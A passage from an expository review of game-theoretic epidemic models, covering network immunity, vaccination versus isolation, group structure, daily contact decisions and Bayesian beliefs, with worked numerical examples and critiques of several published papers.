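| Choice if only isolation is available | isolate | keep meeting |

The person with 20 contacts has ten times as many meetings to lose as the person with 2, but her expected loss from infection is only 6.6 times as large. Each further contact adds less to her risk because she may already have caught the infection from someone else. The expected loss per contact is 48.75 for the person with 2 contacts and about 32 for the person with 20. A meeting is worth 40, so isolating is worthwhile for the first person but not the second. With these numbers, everyone with at least 5 contacts buys protection at the flat price, and everyone with at most 10 isolates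 when isolation is the only option, so people with 5 to 10 contacts would do either.

Letting people cancel only some of their meetings does not change this. If the person with 20 contacts cancelled one meeting, she would reduce her expected loss by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or about 19, but give up the meeting's benefit of 40. Each further cancellation would reduce her expected loss by more than the one before, so each person does best by keeping all her meetings or none.

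The reversal matters for the epidemic because well-connected people both catch and spread infection more easily. *Epidemic Spreading and Equilibrium Social Distancing in Heterogeneous Networks* (Amini and Minca, 2020) gives a formula for R₀, the average number of people each newly infected person infects early in an outbreak. The formula weights a person with d contacts by d(d − 1), so a person with 20 contacts counts 190 times as much as a person with 2. In the population divided equally between these two groups, with a 20% chance of transmission, R₀ is 3.47. It falls to 3.45 if everyone with 2 contacts isolates, and to 0.02 if everyone with 20 contacts gets vaccinated. An epidemic can take off only if R₀ is above 1.

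Players made these choices with the risk per contact fixed at 5%. In a full equilibrium, the risk would depend on their choices. Vaccination by well-connected people would soon lower it, as in the earlier example where only 71% of them ended up buying protection. Isolation by people with few contacts would hardly change it.

### Network immunity

Amini and Minca work out this feedback for an SIR epidemic on a large network where each person's number of contacts is fixed and the links are random. Their central quantity is network immunity, x (1 − p in the earlier notation), the probability that a contact of a susceptible person does not become infected during the epidemic.

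A contact avoids infection if she is immune from the start, or if she is initially susceptible and none of her other contacts infects her. Each of those others fails to infect her with probability 1 − β(1 − x). Suppose that a share R of the population is immune at the start, a share S is susceptible, and both groups have the same degree distribution as the whole population. Then x must satisfy

x = R + S × Σ [d·f(d)/(mean degree)] × (1 − β(1 − x))^(d−1).

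Amini and Minca prove that this equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1 if the infection begins with a positive share of the population. They also prove that in a large network, a susceptible person with d contacts escapes infection with probability (1 − β(1 − x))^d.

In the paper's numerical example, everyone has 10 contacts, 5% of people are infected at the start, nobody is immune, and an infected contact transmits the infection with probability 33%. If nobody isolates, network immunity is 3% and a susceptible person has a 98% risk of infection. If half the susceptible people isolate, network immunity rises to 61.5%, because isolated contacts cannot pass on the infection, and the risk for those who remain active falls to 74%.

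In the game, each person knows how much she would lose from infection and chooses a level of social activity. Infection can become more dangerous as more people catch it, which represents overcrowded hospitals. People choose their activity according to the network immunity they expect, and in equilibrium their choices produce that immunity.

Amini and Minca prove that there is only one such equilibrium under two conditions. First, as people's potential loss rises, the activity level they choose must fall without skipping levels. Second, greater network immunity must make everyone more willing to move up each level. When people expect higher immunity, fewer of them keep their distance, which lowers actual immunity. Expected and actual immunity can therefore be equal at only one point.

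Both conditions hold if the only choice is between full activity and complete isolation. With partial distancing, the second can fail for the same reason that masks can create a critical mass problem. Suppose a person has 20 contacts and can cut the chance of transmission from each infected contact from 50% to 10% by distancing. Distancing lowers her risk of infection by 12 percentage points if all her contacts become infected, but by 36 points if only half of them do. She has more reason to be careful in the safer network, so the proof of a single equilibrium no longer applies.

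Amini and Minca prove that too few people isolate at equilibrium when everyone in the network has the same degree. At the equilibrium, someone is indifferent between isolating and staying active. If she isolates, she is no worse off, but network immunity rises and everyone who stays active becomes safer. A small increase in isolation therefore raises average welfare. The published proof omits the probability of infection from one expression, but the result still holds when the expression is corrected.

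The result has an exception when social contact is so valuable that nobody isolates in equilibrium and a planner would not want anyone to. This case appears in the paper's numerical example. In the same example, when people overestimate network immunity by 1%, fewer isolate and more become infected.

### Who meets whom

All these calculations assume that, given their degrees, people link at random. In reality, people tend to be linked to others like themselves, which is called assortativity. *Strategic Immunization and Group Structure* (Galeotti and Rogers, 2012) isolates its effect in an SIS model with two equally large groups. The model has no explicit network. Everyone has the same number of contacts, and a fixed share of them are in the person's own group. People care about the long-run share of time they spend infected, and they decide once whether to buy permanent, complete immunity.

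When most contacts are within groups, the two groups buy equal amounts of immunity, and the exact share of contacts within groups makes no difference. When most contacts are between groups, as in heterosexual sexual networks, one group free rides on the other. Equal immunisation is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If one group immunises slightly more, the other becomes safer and immunises less, which gives the first group a reason to immunise even more.

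Suppose the number of contacts times the transmission rate is three times the recovery rate, and immunity costs 40% of the value of permanent health. With mostly internal contacts, 44% of each group buy immunity and 22% are infected at any time. With only cross-group contacts, 76% of one group buy immunity and nobody in the other does. Prevalence is 22% in the free-riding group and 10% in the group that immunises, but the free-riders are better off because they save the cost of immunity, so ranking the two groups' welfare by infection rates alone would give the wrong order.

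A planner who wanted to eradicate the infection would need to immunise 67% of the population if most contacts were within groups. If all contacts were between groups, immunising 89% of one group, or 44% of the population, would be enough, because every chain of infection has to pass through that group. Galeotti and Rogers show that in both situations, people's own choices divide immunity between the groups as a planner would, but produce too little of it.

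Contact between groups also magnifies the effect of small differences in cost. Suppose immunity costs 38% of the value of permanent health in one group and 42% in the other. If the groups never meet, 46% and 43% of their members buy it. If 40% of contacts are between groups, 66% and 25% do. The group with cheaper immunity protects the other, whose members have even less reason to pay. Galeotti and Rogers warn that a researcher who ignored this effect would overestimate the underlying difference between the groups.

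### More contacts, or more unequal ones

The degree distribution affects both the risk of infection and people's willingness to protect themselves. Leduc and Momot find that when protection works only against an outside source, people protect themselves less if their contacts tend to have higher degrees. When protection also works against infection from contacts, the effect can go either way, because better-connected contacts are more exposed to infection but also more likely to have protected themselves.

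Inequality in degree can even reduce infection when protection has a flat price. In the earlier equilibrium, where half the population has 2 contacts and half has 20, about 35% of people buy protection and 4.5% become infected. If everyone had the mean of 11 contacts instead, 48% would buy protection, but 10% would become infected. In the unequal population, everyone who buys protection has 20 contacts, and protecting these people does the most good. People with 2 contacts are fairly safe without protection.

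This comparison may not hold in general. Galeotti and Rogers (2015), in *Diffusion and protection across a random graph*, conclude that the effects of network structure on immunisation, prevalence and welfare depend on the details of how the infection spreads.

### Protection that wears off

The contrast between a flat price and a price per meeting reappears when protection has a limited life. Cerdeiro (2015), in *Contagion Exposure and Protection Technology*, studies an SIS model in which people meet in random pairs, some more often than others. Protection can last anywhere from a single meeting, as with hand sanitiser, to a lifetime, as with a vaccine that never expires. Cerdeiro proves that below a critical durability, protection appeals most to people who meet others rarely. Above it, protection appeals to people who meet others often, although the most exposed may go without it if it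 is not effective enough.

The calculation for single-use protection is simple. Suppose a person has a meeting with probability m in each period, and catches the infection at an unprotected meeting with probability r. If she recovers with probability a per period, she spends a share mr/(mr + a) of her time ill. Complete protection at every meeting costs her cm per period. If each period of illness costs 1, protection pays when

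r/(mr + a) > c.

The left-hand side falls as m rises, because someone who meets people often is more likely to be ill already, and exposure then does her no further harm. With r = 10%, a = 5% and c = 1, someone who meets people in 20% of periods would be ill 29% of the time and prefers to pay 0.2 per period for protection. Someone who meets people in 80% of periods would be ill 62% of the time, but goes without protection because it would cost her 0.8 per period.

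Durability also changes how infection and protection respond as a whole society becomes denser. With single-use protection, infection rises as meetings become more frequent, while protection is most common at intermediate frequencies. With a durable and perfect vaccine, protection keeps rising, and infection can fall once meetings are frequent enough to make people vaccinate, so a denser city could have less infection than a sparser one. Neither kind of protection eradicates a disease that would persist without it, however cheap it is, because people stop buying it when infection becomes rare.

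Some protection is lost when it fails, as in Cerdeiro's example of antivirus software that has to be reinstalled after an infection. This makes protection choices strategic complements, since a purchase lasts longer when fewer other people are infected. Suppose everyone has a meeting in half of all periods, and an infected partner transmits with probability 50%, or 20% to someone with protection. Illness lasts 20 periods on average, and protection costs as much as 7 periods of illness. If nobody buys protection, 80% of people are infected at any time, and replacing it after every infection would be too expensive. If everybody buys it, 50% are infected and it is worth the price. Protection is worth buying when prevalence is below about 66%.

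Complementarity makes eradication possible without intervention, because people are most willing to protect themselves when infection is rare. It can also leave a population stuck without protection. Cerdeiro finds that a denser population needs a larger push to move from that outcome to eradication.

### Choosing contacts and protection together

People can usually respond to an epidemic by getting vaccinated, meeting fewer people, or both. Players then choose their degree instead of just knowing it. In *Interaction, Protection and Epidemics* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014), players choose how much to interact and whether to buy complete protection at a flat price. They mix at random, and anyone infected in the first of two periods loses the benefits of interaction in the second.

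When everyone values interaction equally, the model has exactly one equilibrium. In it, people who buy protection meet as many others as they would if there were no disease, while the rest cut back. The model therefore predicts that people with more contacts are more likely to have protection, partly because having protection leads people to keep more contacts.

Protection is worth less to a person who can cut back on meetings. Suppose k meetings are worth k(20 − k) to her, which peaks at 100 with ten meetings. Each meeting adds 5 percentage points to her risk of infection, and if infected she loses the 100 she would have gained in the next period. If she has to keep all ten meetings, protection is worth 50 to her. If she can choose, she does best with 7.5 meetings on average. She then loses 6.25 from meeting less, but her expected loss from infection falls to 37.5, so protection is worth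 only 43.75. At a price of 47, she would buy it if her meetings were fixed but not if she could cut back.

Infection can therefore be higher when people are able to cut back on meetings. At that price, a person with fixed meetings buys protection once the risk per meeting reaches 4.7%, while a person who can cut back waits until it reaches 5.4%. Goyal and Vigier prove that whenever some but not all people buy protection in both versions of the model, fewer buy it and more become infected in the version where people choose how much to interact. Unprotected people cut back in that version, but not by enough to offset the drop in protection.

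When a disease is not very contagious, nobody buys protection and people respond only by meeting less. Beyond a certain level of contagiousness, protection becomes worthwhile, and as more people buy it, they start to meet more again. As contagiousness increases, infection can rise at first and then fall.

The value of interaction matters in a similar way. If protection is unavailable, people who value meetings more have more of them and more become infected. If some people already buy protection, a higher value of meetings leads more people to buy it, and infection falls. Goyal and Vigier extend this to two communities that value interaction differently. When the communities are kept apart, the one that values interaction more has more protection, more interaction and less infection. When they mix, protection rises further in that community and falls in the other, where infection increases.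 Goyal and Vigier suggest subsidizing protection for the people who value interaction least, because this reduces other people's purchases of protection the least.

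## Daily contact decisions when neighbours' infection is visible or hidden

In most of the games so far, people decide once how to protect themselves. But people can also decide each day whom to meet, and their choices affect who is infected the next day. Whether infection is visible also matters more in these daily games. Someone who knows which of her friends is infected can cancel one dinner instead of having to consider cancelling them all.

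### When everyone knows who is sick

*Disease dynamics on a network game* (Eksin, Shamma and Weitz, 2016) models an SIS infection on a contact network where every player knows who is sick. Each day, players choose an activity level a between 0 (complete isolation) and 1 (normal life). A sick player infects a healthy contact with probability β times the product of their activity levels, so no infection passes between them if either isolates completely. A sick player recovers with probability δ per day.

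A player's payoff for the day is proportional to

- a × (c₀ − c₁ × number of active sick contacts) if she is healthy,
- a × (c₀ − c₂ × number of active healthy contacts) if she is sick.

Here c₀ is the value of socialising, c₁ is risk aversion, and c₂ is empathy, a sick person's concern about infecting others. The payoff adds up the risks from separate contacts, which slightly overstates the total risk. Since the payoff is proportional to a, a player does best by living normally if the bracket is positive and by isolating completely if it is negative.

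Suppose c₀ is 1 and four people form a star in which the centre is sick and the three leaves are healthy. A leaf has one sick contact, so she considers isolating only if c₁ is above 1. The centre has three healthy contacts and considers isolating only if c₂ is above 1/3.

| | Empathy below 1/3 | Empathy above 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion below 1 | everyone is active | the centre isolates |
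| Risk aversion above 1 | the three leaves isolate | either the centre or the leaves isolate |

The bottom right cell has two equilibria. In one, the centre isolates and the leaves live normally because they are safe. Since all the leaves are active, the centre has a reason to keep isolating. In the other, the leaves isolate and the centre lives normally because it has nobody to infect. The centre's activity then gives the leaves a reason to keep isolating. Isolation by the sick and isolation by the healthy are therefore strategic substitutes.

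Both equilibria stop the infection from spreading until the centre recovers, but the total payoff is 3 when one person stays at home and 1 when three people do. The price of anarchy, here the total payoff of the worst equilibrium divided by the optimal total payoff, is 1/3. In a star of n people it is 1/(n − 1).

The outcome can be worse when there is only one equilibrium. With c₁ = 0.99 and c₂ = 0.33, all four people are active and each has a payoff of 0.01, because the danger almost cancels the benefit of socialising. Their total payoff is 0.04, compared with 3 if the centre isolated. Eksin and colleagues describe an example of this kind, but it contradicts their general lower bound on the price of anarchy. The bound would be about 0.26 here, while the actual value is 0.013.

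An equilibrium is easy to compute in this game. The procedure finds everyone who would be active whatever the others did, then everyone who would isolate given those active players, and repeats both steps until no more choices can be settled, which takes at most n rounds. If some players remain undecided, one equilibrium has the sick among them isolate and the healthy stay active. The simulations in the 2016 paper use this equilibrium, so they exclude the opposite arrangement, in which the healthy isolate and the sick are active.

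### Why empathy matters more than risk aversion

If nobody changes their behaviour, an SIS infection on a network dies out quickly when βλ/δ is below 1. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which records who is linked to whom. It equals k if everyone has k contacts, and it exceeds the average number of contacts if that number varies from person to person.

Eksin and colleagues find that when the sick have no empathy, this threshold is the same for every level of risk aversion between 0 and 1. This is because risk aversion hardly changes behaviour at the start of an outbreak. A healthy player with c₁ = 0.4, for example, isolates only if she has at least three active sick contacts. Hardly anyone has three when the infection first appears, so it grows as if people had no concern about it. Once it is common, more players reach their limit and isolate, so risk aversion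 can lower prevalence without preventing the outbreak.

The paper also concludes that healthy people cannot reliably eradicate the disease by themselves "no matter how risk averse" they are. This holds only if they would tolerate one sick contact. If c₁ exceeds c₀, a single active sick contact makes a healthy player isolate, so the infection cannot cross any link and disappears as the sick recover, as in the bottom left cell of the table.

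In *Disease dynamics in a stochastic network game*, the published version of the paper, Eksin, Shamma and Weitz (2017) give two reasons why empathy is more effective. First, when few people are sick, a healthy person has few sick contacts to worry about, but a sick person has many healthy ones. A sick person with 20 healthy contacts isolates if c₂ is above 0.05, whereas each of those contacts would need a c₁ above 1 to isolate because of her. Second, her isolation protects all 20 contacts, while isolation by one of them prevents only one possible infection.

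Empathy also most affects the people who could infect the most others. In the earlier population, half the people have 2 contacts and half have 20. If β is 10% and δ is 20% per day, sick people take five days on average to recover and infect at most half of their active contacts. Without empathy, the upper limit on R₀, measured here from a randomly chosen first case, is 5.5. With c₂ = 0.1, a sick person with 20 contacts isolates and a sick person with 2 does not, which lowers the limit to 0.5.

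A randomly chosen first case can be misleading, because infection soon reaches people with many contacts. Eksin and colleagues therefore also calculate how many people the first case infects when a person's chance of being that case is proportional to their number of contacts. They tested both measures on networks of 100 people in which a few have very many contacts, with δ = 20% and βλ/δ between 2.65 and 8. By the second measure, the critical level of empathy is 0.11 when β is 10% and 0.33 when β is 30%. Above these levels, infection usually died out quickly for any c₁ up to 1, even when everyone started out sick. Without empathy, and with everyone sick at the start, high risk aversion helped to eliminate the disease only at the lowest infection rate.

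The all-or-nothing choice between normal life and complete isolation depends on the shape of the payoff and does not arise in every game with visible infection. In *The Spread of an Epidemic*, Karmakar, Podder and colleagues (2023) assume that a person catches the infection only if her exposure exceeds her immunity. Exposure is her activity level times the infected share of her contacts' activity. If that share is 50% and her immunity is 0.2, she chooses an activity level of 0.4, the highest at which she is safe. People who are already infected can no longer avoid infection, so they live normally.

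### Choosing which infected friends to meet

Lagos and colleagues compare visible and hidden infection in a single SIR epidemic model. Their players are selfish and can treat each contact differently. Each day, player i chooses a probability of agreeing to meet each neighbour, and they meet only if both agree. Meeting neighbour j is worth s to her. An infected neighbour transmits the infection at a meeting with probability p, and catching it lowers her payoff by G.

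In the first version, players know their own health and their neighbours'. Infected and immune players have no further risk to avoid, so they agree to every meeting. Two healthy neighbours also agree to meet. The only difficult decision is whether a healthy player should meet her infected neighbours.

If she already meets k infected neighbours, one more can make a difference only if the others all fail to infect her. Another meeting therefore adds

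p(1 − p)^k

to her risk. If she met no other infected neighbour, she would accept a meeting worth more than Gp. If she meets any infected neighbours at all, she should choose those whose company she values most.

The published procedure ranks infected neighbours by the value of meeting them and stops at the first one who isn't worth the added risk, which can be too early. Suppose that G is 100, p is 50%, and she has two infected friends whose company is worth 45 each. Meeting one carries an expected loss of 50, so the procedure stops and she meets neither. But meeting both carries an expected loss of only 75 and is worth 90. To find the best response, she has to compare the total payoffs from meeting nobody, her favourite infected friend, her two favourites, and so on.

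If Gp is high enough, a healthy player with few infected neighbours refuses contact with all of them. Lagos and colleagues note that when every healthy player does this, the healthy keep meeting one another, while the infected want contact but can't get it. The infection then can't spread. When infection is visible, selfishness alone can therefore stop an epidemic, without the empathy that Eksin and colleagues found so important. In the Eksin model, a healthy player can't avoid one sick contact without giving up all her other contacts.

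### Full isolation or no isolation

Hidden infection makes the general problem far harder to solve. If each of 20 people is either healthy or infected, there are about a million possible combinations, and a player might need beliefs about all of them. Huang and Zhu point out that computing equilibrium strategies is intractable in most partially observable games of this kind. Lagos and colleagues avoid this in their second version by giving everyone the same two numbers, the shares of the population that are ill and recovered. Players don't remember earlier figures, and they treat their neighbours' infections as independent.

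A player now has no reason to treat one neighbour differently from another, provided that all meetings are worth the same to her. She chooses one probability, q, of agreeing to each meeting. Suppose m of her neighbours are willing to meet, and each meeting would infect her with probability b. Write L for the loss G multiplied by the probability that she can still catch the infection. Her expected payoff is

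smq − L × [1 − (1 − bq)^m].

The benefit rises in a straight line with q, but the expected loss rises ever more slowly, as it did with the number of contacts in the earlier example with a price per meeting. The second derivative of the payoff with respect to q is

L × m(m − 1) × b² × (1 − bq)^(m−2),

which is never negative. The payoff is therefore convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards, and its highest point is at q = 0 or q = 1.

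For example, suppose a meeting is worth 40, b = 5%, L = 1,000 and 12 neighbours are willing to meet. If the player meets all of them, she gains 480 and expects to lose about 460, so she is 20 better off than if she stayed at home. If she tosses a coin for each invitation, she gains 240 on average but expects to lose 262, so halving her contacts is worse than meeting everyone or no one.

She goes out if her gain from meeting m willing neighbours, sm, is greater than her expected loss, L × [1 − (1 − b)^m]. With the numbers from the example with a price per meeting, she needs at least 11 willing neighbours. When fewer neighbours are willing to meet, her expected loss falls by a smaller proportion than her gain. Decisions to isolate are therefore strategic complements, meaning that isolation by others gives her more reason to isolate, even though it makes her safer.

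Isolation can spread as a result. Suppose 12 friends all know one another and nobody else. Each has 11 contacts, so they can all go out in equilibrium, with a payoff of about 9 each. If one of them is much more vulnerable than the rest and stays at home, each of the others has only ten friends willing to meet. Ten meetings are worth 400 but carry an expected loss of 401, so everybody stays at home.

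Lagos and colleagues use an algorithm that follows this chain reaction. It starts with everyone willing to go out and sends home each player who would do better in isolation. It then recounts everyone's willing neighbours and repeats the check. Nobody who has gone home wants to come back, because the number of willing neighbours can only fall. Each player switches at most once, so the process must end.

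This gives the equilibrium with the most social contact. If all players have the same payoffs and need at least 11 willing neighbours to go out, the players who go out are the largest group in which everyone has at least 11 contacts within the group. No player is worse off that day in this equilibrium than in any other. Anyone who goes out in a less sociable equilibrium also goes out in this one and has at least as many people to meet. Anyone who stays at home in a less sociable equilibrium gets 0, which they can also get in this one by staying at home. The comparison leaves out the infections that these meetings cause on later days.

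Universal isolation is always an equilibrium too, whether infection is visible or hidden. If nobody else is willing to meet, a player's willingness has no effect, so she loses nothing by staying at home. This equilibrium is fragile because it depends on players being unable to plan together. Any two healthy neighbours would gain by agreeing to meet if infection is visible, but a larger group might have to agree if it is hidden, as with the 12 friends.

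### What the simulation found

Lagos and colleagues simulated both versions on a random network of 1,000 people with an average of 10 contacts each. They set R₀ at 2 and started with 1% of people infected, each of whom recovered after 14 days. One person in five was vulnerable, with G = 10,000, and the others had G = 1,000. The value of a meeting was a random number between 0 and 1. Players repeated the most sociable equilibrium every day.

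| | Peak infection | Total infection | Minimum sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game | 30.3% | 78.7% | 100% |
| Neighbours' status known | 9.1% | 43.7% | 94.2% |
| Only population shares known | 4.2% | 33.5% | 22.9% |

Fewer players became infected when they knew only population-wide infection levels, but at the worst point they gave up more than three-quarters of their social contact, measured as the share of possible meetings that took place. Average payoffs were much higher when players knew their neighbours' status, especially for vulnerable players.

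The model's parameter values explain why so many people stay at home when infection is hidden. A meeting with an infected contact transmits the infection with probability 1.58%. On the first day, when 1% of people are infected, a vulnerable player's expected loss from a meeting is about 1.6. This is more than any meeting is worth, so all vulnerable players stay at home. The expected loss for other players is about 0.16, so only those who place little value on company stay at home. If 4% of people were infected and hardly anyone had recovered, their expected loss would be about 0.6, and most of them would stay at home too.

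The reported total of 43.7% for visible infection does not follow from the published values. Meeting an infected friend would bring a healthy player an expected loss of at least 15.8 and a benefit of at most 1. Under the model's rule, healthy players would therefore refuse every infected friend, and nobody beyond the first 1% would catch the infection. A healthy player would meet a single infected friend only if G were below about 63, so the simulation must have differed from its description. This makes the comparison between visible and hidden infection unreliable as a measurement. If the stated values were right, visible infection would lead to less illness as well as more social life.

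The figures for hidden infection vary even when the setting is the same. The paper repeats this setting as a baseline in its tests of biased information and of network shape, where total infection is 25.6% and 31.2% instead of 33.5%. Each simulation involves chance, and the tables give no range of outcomes. The spread of 8 percentage points is almost as large as the 10-point gap in total infection between the two kinds of information. Peak infection is more consistent, at 3.5% to 4.2%. Minimum sociability varies from 22.9% to 36.1%, far below the 94.2% with visible infection.

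The formula for hidden infection also appears to count recovery twice. The paper defines the ill share as people who are infected and have not yet recovered, then multiplies it by the share who have not recovered to get the chance that a contact is ill. If 5% of people are ill and 30% have recovered, the formula gives 3.5% instead of 5%. The error is negligible at first but grows as people recover, so players relax too early.

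The two versions also differ in whether players know their own health. Players with local information know it, along with their neighbours' health, but players with statistical information know neither, so their decisions cannot depend on whether they are ill or immune. In that version, an infected player who places little value on social contact stays at home to avoid an infection she already has, and so infects nobody even though she has no empathy. An immune player may also stay at home, which reduces social contact without making anyone safer. Part of the gap between 94.2% and 22.9% may therefore come from players not knowing their own health. To isolate the value of knowing neighbours' status, the simulation would need a third version in which players know their own health and the population shares but not who else is ill.

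### Myopic players and independent neighbours

The players in both models are myopic. Eksin and colleagues defend this assumption as reasonable because predicting the course of an epidemic is so complex. But they also point out that in an SIS epidemic, a sick person who infects others raises her own chance of catching the disease again after she recovers. Myopic players ignore this selfish reason to be careful, so the model may exaggerate how much empathy matters.

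Myopia can also make healthy people too careful. Huang and Zhu describe a mean-field model by Reluga in which players look ahead over a whole SIR epidemic. Suppose infection means a loss of 1, and a healthy player's expected loss over the rest of the epidemic is 0.4 even if she stays healthy today. Avoiding infection today then reduces her expected loss by only 0.6. The myopic players of Lagos and colleagues count the full loss every day, which would be right only for someone who expects no further risk.

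In Reluga's equilibrium, people start distancing only when the epidemic is well under way and stop before it ends. If they know when a vaccine will arrive, they keep distancing until that day, because people who avoid infection now may never be infected. Distancing saves half the cost of infection per person if the vaccine arrives after 8.6 average infectious periods, and 80% if it arrives after 6.5.

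People who plan ahead may still behave as if they were simply reacting to current infections. *Understanding Nash epidemics* (Schnyder, Molina and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact solution for a mean-field game over the whole course of an epidemic, and proves that the strength of social distancing is proportional to prevalence and to the perceived cost of infection. In *Mean-field game approach to epidemic propagation on networks* (2025), people's effort in anticipation of infection can be brief if the social cost of that effort rises with the number of contacts, and long if the cost is the same for everyone.

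Mean-field games of distancing also tend to have fewer equilibria. *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (2026) reports a proof that the equilibrium is unique for an SIR epidemic with no fixed end, and takes first steps towards a similar proof for a disease without recovery and a game of fixed length. In the network game of Lagos and colleagues, universal isolation is an equilibrium because a meeting needs two willing people, whereas a player in a mean-field game faces only the population's average behaviour and doesn't need any particular person's consent.

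The all-or-nothing result does not depend on the other simplification, that neighbours' infections are independent. If a player knew how many of her neighbours were infected but not which ones, her payoff would still be convex in q, whatever the number. If she doesn't know the number, her expected payoff is an average of these convex functions, which is also convex, so she still isolates fully or not at all.

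Correlation changes the point at which a player isolates. As in the earlier household example, the formula overstates her risk if she ignores correlation, so she stays at home too readily. Using the population's average infection rate can cause a larger error in either direction. If 1% of the country is ill during a local outbreak but a quarter of her colleagues are infected, she would go to work as if her risk were average, while someone in an unaffected town might isolate for no benefit.

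### Forming links without seeing infection

The all-or-nothing result also depends on every meeting being worth the same. If the first friend someone sees in a day is worth more to her than the tenth, she may prefer to see a few friends rather than all or none. Xu (2016), in *Stochastic Epidemic Networks with Strategic Link Formation*, studies such a game, in which players choose how many links to form without knowing who is infected.

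The infection follows an SIS process in a large population. A healthy player with a links to randomly chosen people receives a benefit of u(a) per unit of time, which rises at first, peaks at W links and then falls. She catches the infection at rate βθa, where θ is the infected share of the population. An infected player can form no links and gets no benefit until she recovers, which happens at rate δ. Players are not myopic, but they discount future benefits at rate ρ. They do best by choosing the a that maximises

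u(a)/(ρ + δ + βθa).

If everyone kept a fixed number of links, infection would persist only above a critical number. New infections occur at rate (1 − θ)βθa and recoveries at rate δθ. These are equal when

θ = 1 − δ/(βa),

which is positive only if a is greater than δ/β. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, infection dies out if people have three links or fewer.

Strategic players form more than the critical number of links. If the infection were about to disappear, links would carry almost no risk and everyone would want close to W of them, which is enough to keep the infection going as long as W is greater than δ/β. Xu proves that there is exactly one equilibrium and that infection persists in it. Cerdeiro similarly finds that people stop buying protection when infection becomes rare, but in Xu's model a return to normal social life is enough to sustain the disease.

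Suppose that u(a) = a(20 − a) and ρ = 0.05. Without infection, everyone would want ten links, where u peaks. In equilibrium they form 6.6, and 55% of people are infected at any time. In Xu's own example, which has the same β, δ and ρ, players form 4.47 links, so about a third of them are infected.

The population would do best if everyone formed exactly the critical number of links, which is three in both examples. Nobody would then be infected in the long run. With the payoff a(20 − a), everyone would receive 51 per unit of time, compared with an average of about 40 in equilibrium. The price of anarchy, here the optimal payoff divided by the equilibrium payoff, is therefore about 1.27. But three links per person is not an equilibrium, because once infection is gone, each player sees no risk in adding a fourth.

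Xu's claim that the disease never dies out, however slowly it spreads, holds only if W exceeds δ/β. In the example with a peak at ten links, infection dies out if β is 0.03 or lower, because even people who ignore it form too few links to sustain it.

The population in Xu's model moves towards the same equilibrium as before even when players can observe the infected share at every moment and respond as if it would stay the same. They form more links when the share is low and fewer when it is high. Players still cannot tell whether a particular person is infected. If they could, they would have no reason to link to anyone infected, and the infection could not spread.

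Players' responses also change how many people an authority should immunise, because people who aren't immune form more links when links become safer. If everyone kept 4.47 links, immunising a third of the population would be enough to end the infection. In Xu's example, when immunising a person costs 0.3 times as much as an infection, the authority should immunise everyone, and one that overlooked players' responses would pay over 30% more than necessary.

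The advice to immunise everyone assumes that people would want ever more links as the risk disappeared. If they never want more than ten, immunising 70% of them is enough. A person with ten links then has, on average, only three links to people who can be infected, which is the critical number.

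## Beliefs about one's own infection and about particular neighbours

In most of the games with hidden infection so far, players gave every contact the same chance of being infected, usually the population average. Real people can also use evidence such as feeling well or a flatmate's recent positive test to revise their beliefs about themselves and about particular contacts.

### How evidence changes a belief

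Suppose 5% of people are infected, 40% of infections cause no symptoms, and nothing else causes similar symptoms. Out of 1,000 people, 50 are infected, and 20 of those feel well. So do the 950 healthy people. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone without symptoms is infected is the number of infected people who feel well divided by the number of all people who feel well:

20/(20 + 950) = 2.1%.

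Now a friend she met yesterday tests positive. He had a 20% chance of infecting her, and it is too early for symptoms from that meeting. The probability that she was healthy before and he did not infect her is 0.979 × 0.8, or about 78%, so her chance of being infected has risen to about 22%. If she still feels well once the usual time for symptoms has passed, it falls to 11%, because 60% of new infections would have caused symptoms by then. These figures ignore the possibility that she infected him, which would make his test result further evidence that she is infected.

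Local evidence also links the risks of people who never meet. Suppose Ben and Carla each have lunch with Dan, who has a 5% chance of being infected and, if infected, a 20% chance of infecting each of them. Ben and Carla each also have a 2.1% chance of infection from other sources, which brings their individual risk to 3%. If Ben tests positive, Dan's chance of being infected rises from 5% to 36% because he is a likely source. Carla's rises from 3% to 9%, although she has had no contact with Ben. Anyone who meets both Ben and Carla faces correlated risks.

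One positive test hardly changes prevalence in a city, so a player who follows only the case count would learn nothing from it. The 2.1% in the example is an average over people with and without infected contacts. Suppose 5% of those who feel well recently met someone infected, as she did. If their chance of being infected is 21% and everyone else's is 1.1%, the average is 2.1%. A player who relies on prevalence uses 2.1% for both groups, which is a tenth of the correct figure for people with an infected contact and about twice the correct figure for the others.

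### Less to gain, more harm to do

Someone who suspects she is infected gains less from protecting herself, but she may still want to take precautions to avoid infecting others.

Write A for the probability a person assigns to being infected. In the running example, a healthy person who meets ten contacts expects to lose 9.6 units. Let h be the cost she bears for going out while infected, whether from concern for others, guilt or a fine. She goes out if the benefit exceeds

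9.6 × (1 − A) + h × A.

As A rises, this total falls if h is below 9.6 and rises if h is above it. The same news can therefore lead one person to go out and another to stay at home. A man who doesn't care about infecting others (h = 0) and values an evening out at 9 stays at home when A is 2.1%, because his expected loss from going out is 9.4. If a friend's positive test raises A to 22%, his expected loss falls to 7.5 and he goes out, although he is now about ten times as likely to infect someone. A woman with h = 20 who values the evening at 10 goes out before the news but stays at home after it, because her expected loss rises from 9.8 to 11.9.

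Bremaud, Giraud and Ullmo (2024), in *Mean Field Game Approach to Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions in a Social Structure model*, include only the lower gain from protection. In their model, people with symptoms isolate by assumption. People with symptomless infections notice nothing, suffer no harm and behave as if they were healthy. Let μ be the share of people who would have no symptoms, and φ the probability that a person's past exposure has infected her, before she takes her lack of symptoms into account. Their cost formula implies that a new exposure can harm someone who still feels well with probability

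(1 − μ)(1 − φ)/(1 − (1 − μ)φ).

If μ is 40%, this falls from 60% at the start of the epidemic to 43% once φ reaches 50%. Avoiding a given exposure is then worth about 30% less to her than at the start. Bremaud and colleagues solve their model only for μ close to zero and state that a larger μ would not change the epidemic qualitatively.

### Symptomless spread as a mean-field game

Olmez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Presymptomatic Spread in Epidemics via Mean-Field Games*, combine both effects. Their players are infectious before they have symptoms and learn they are infected only when symptoms appear. At every moment, a player chooses an activity level u between 0 and 1. Full activity brings a reward of α, but a fully active infected player also incurs a penalty of 1 for endangering others. Since α is below 1, a player who knows she is infected isolates.

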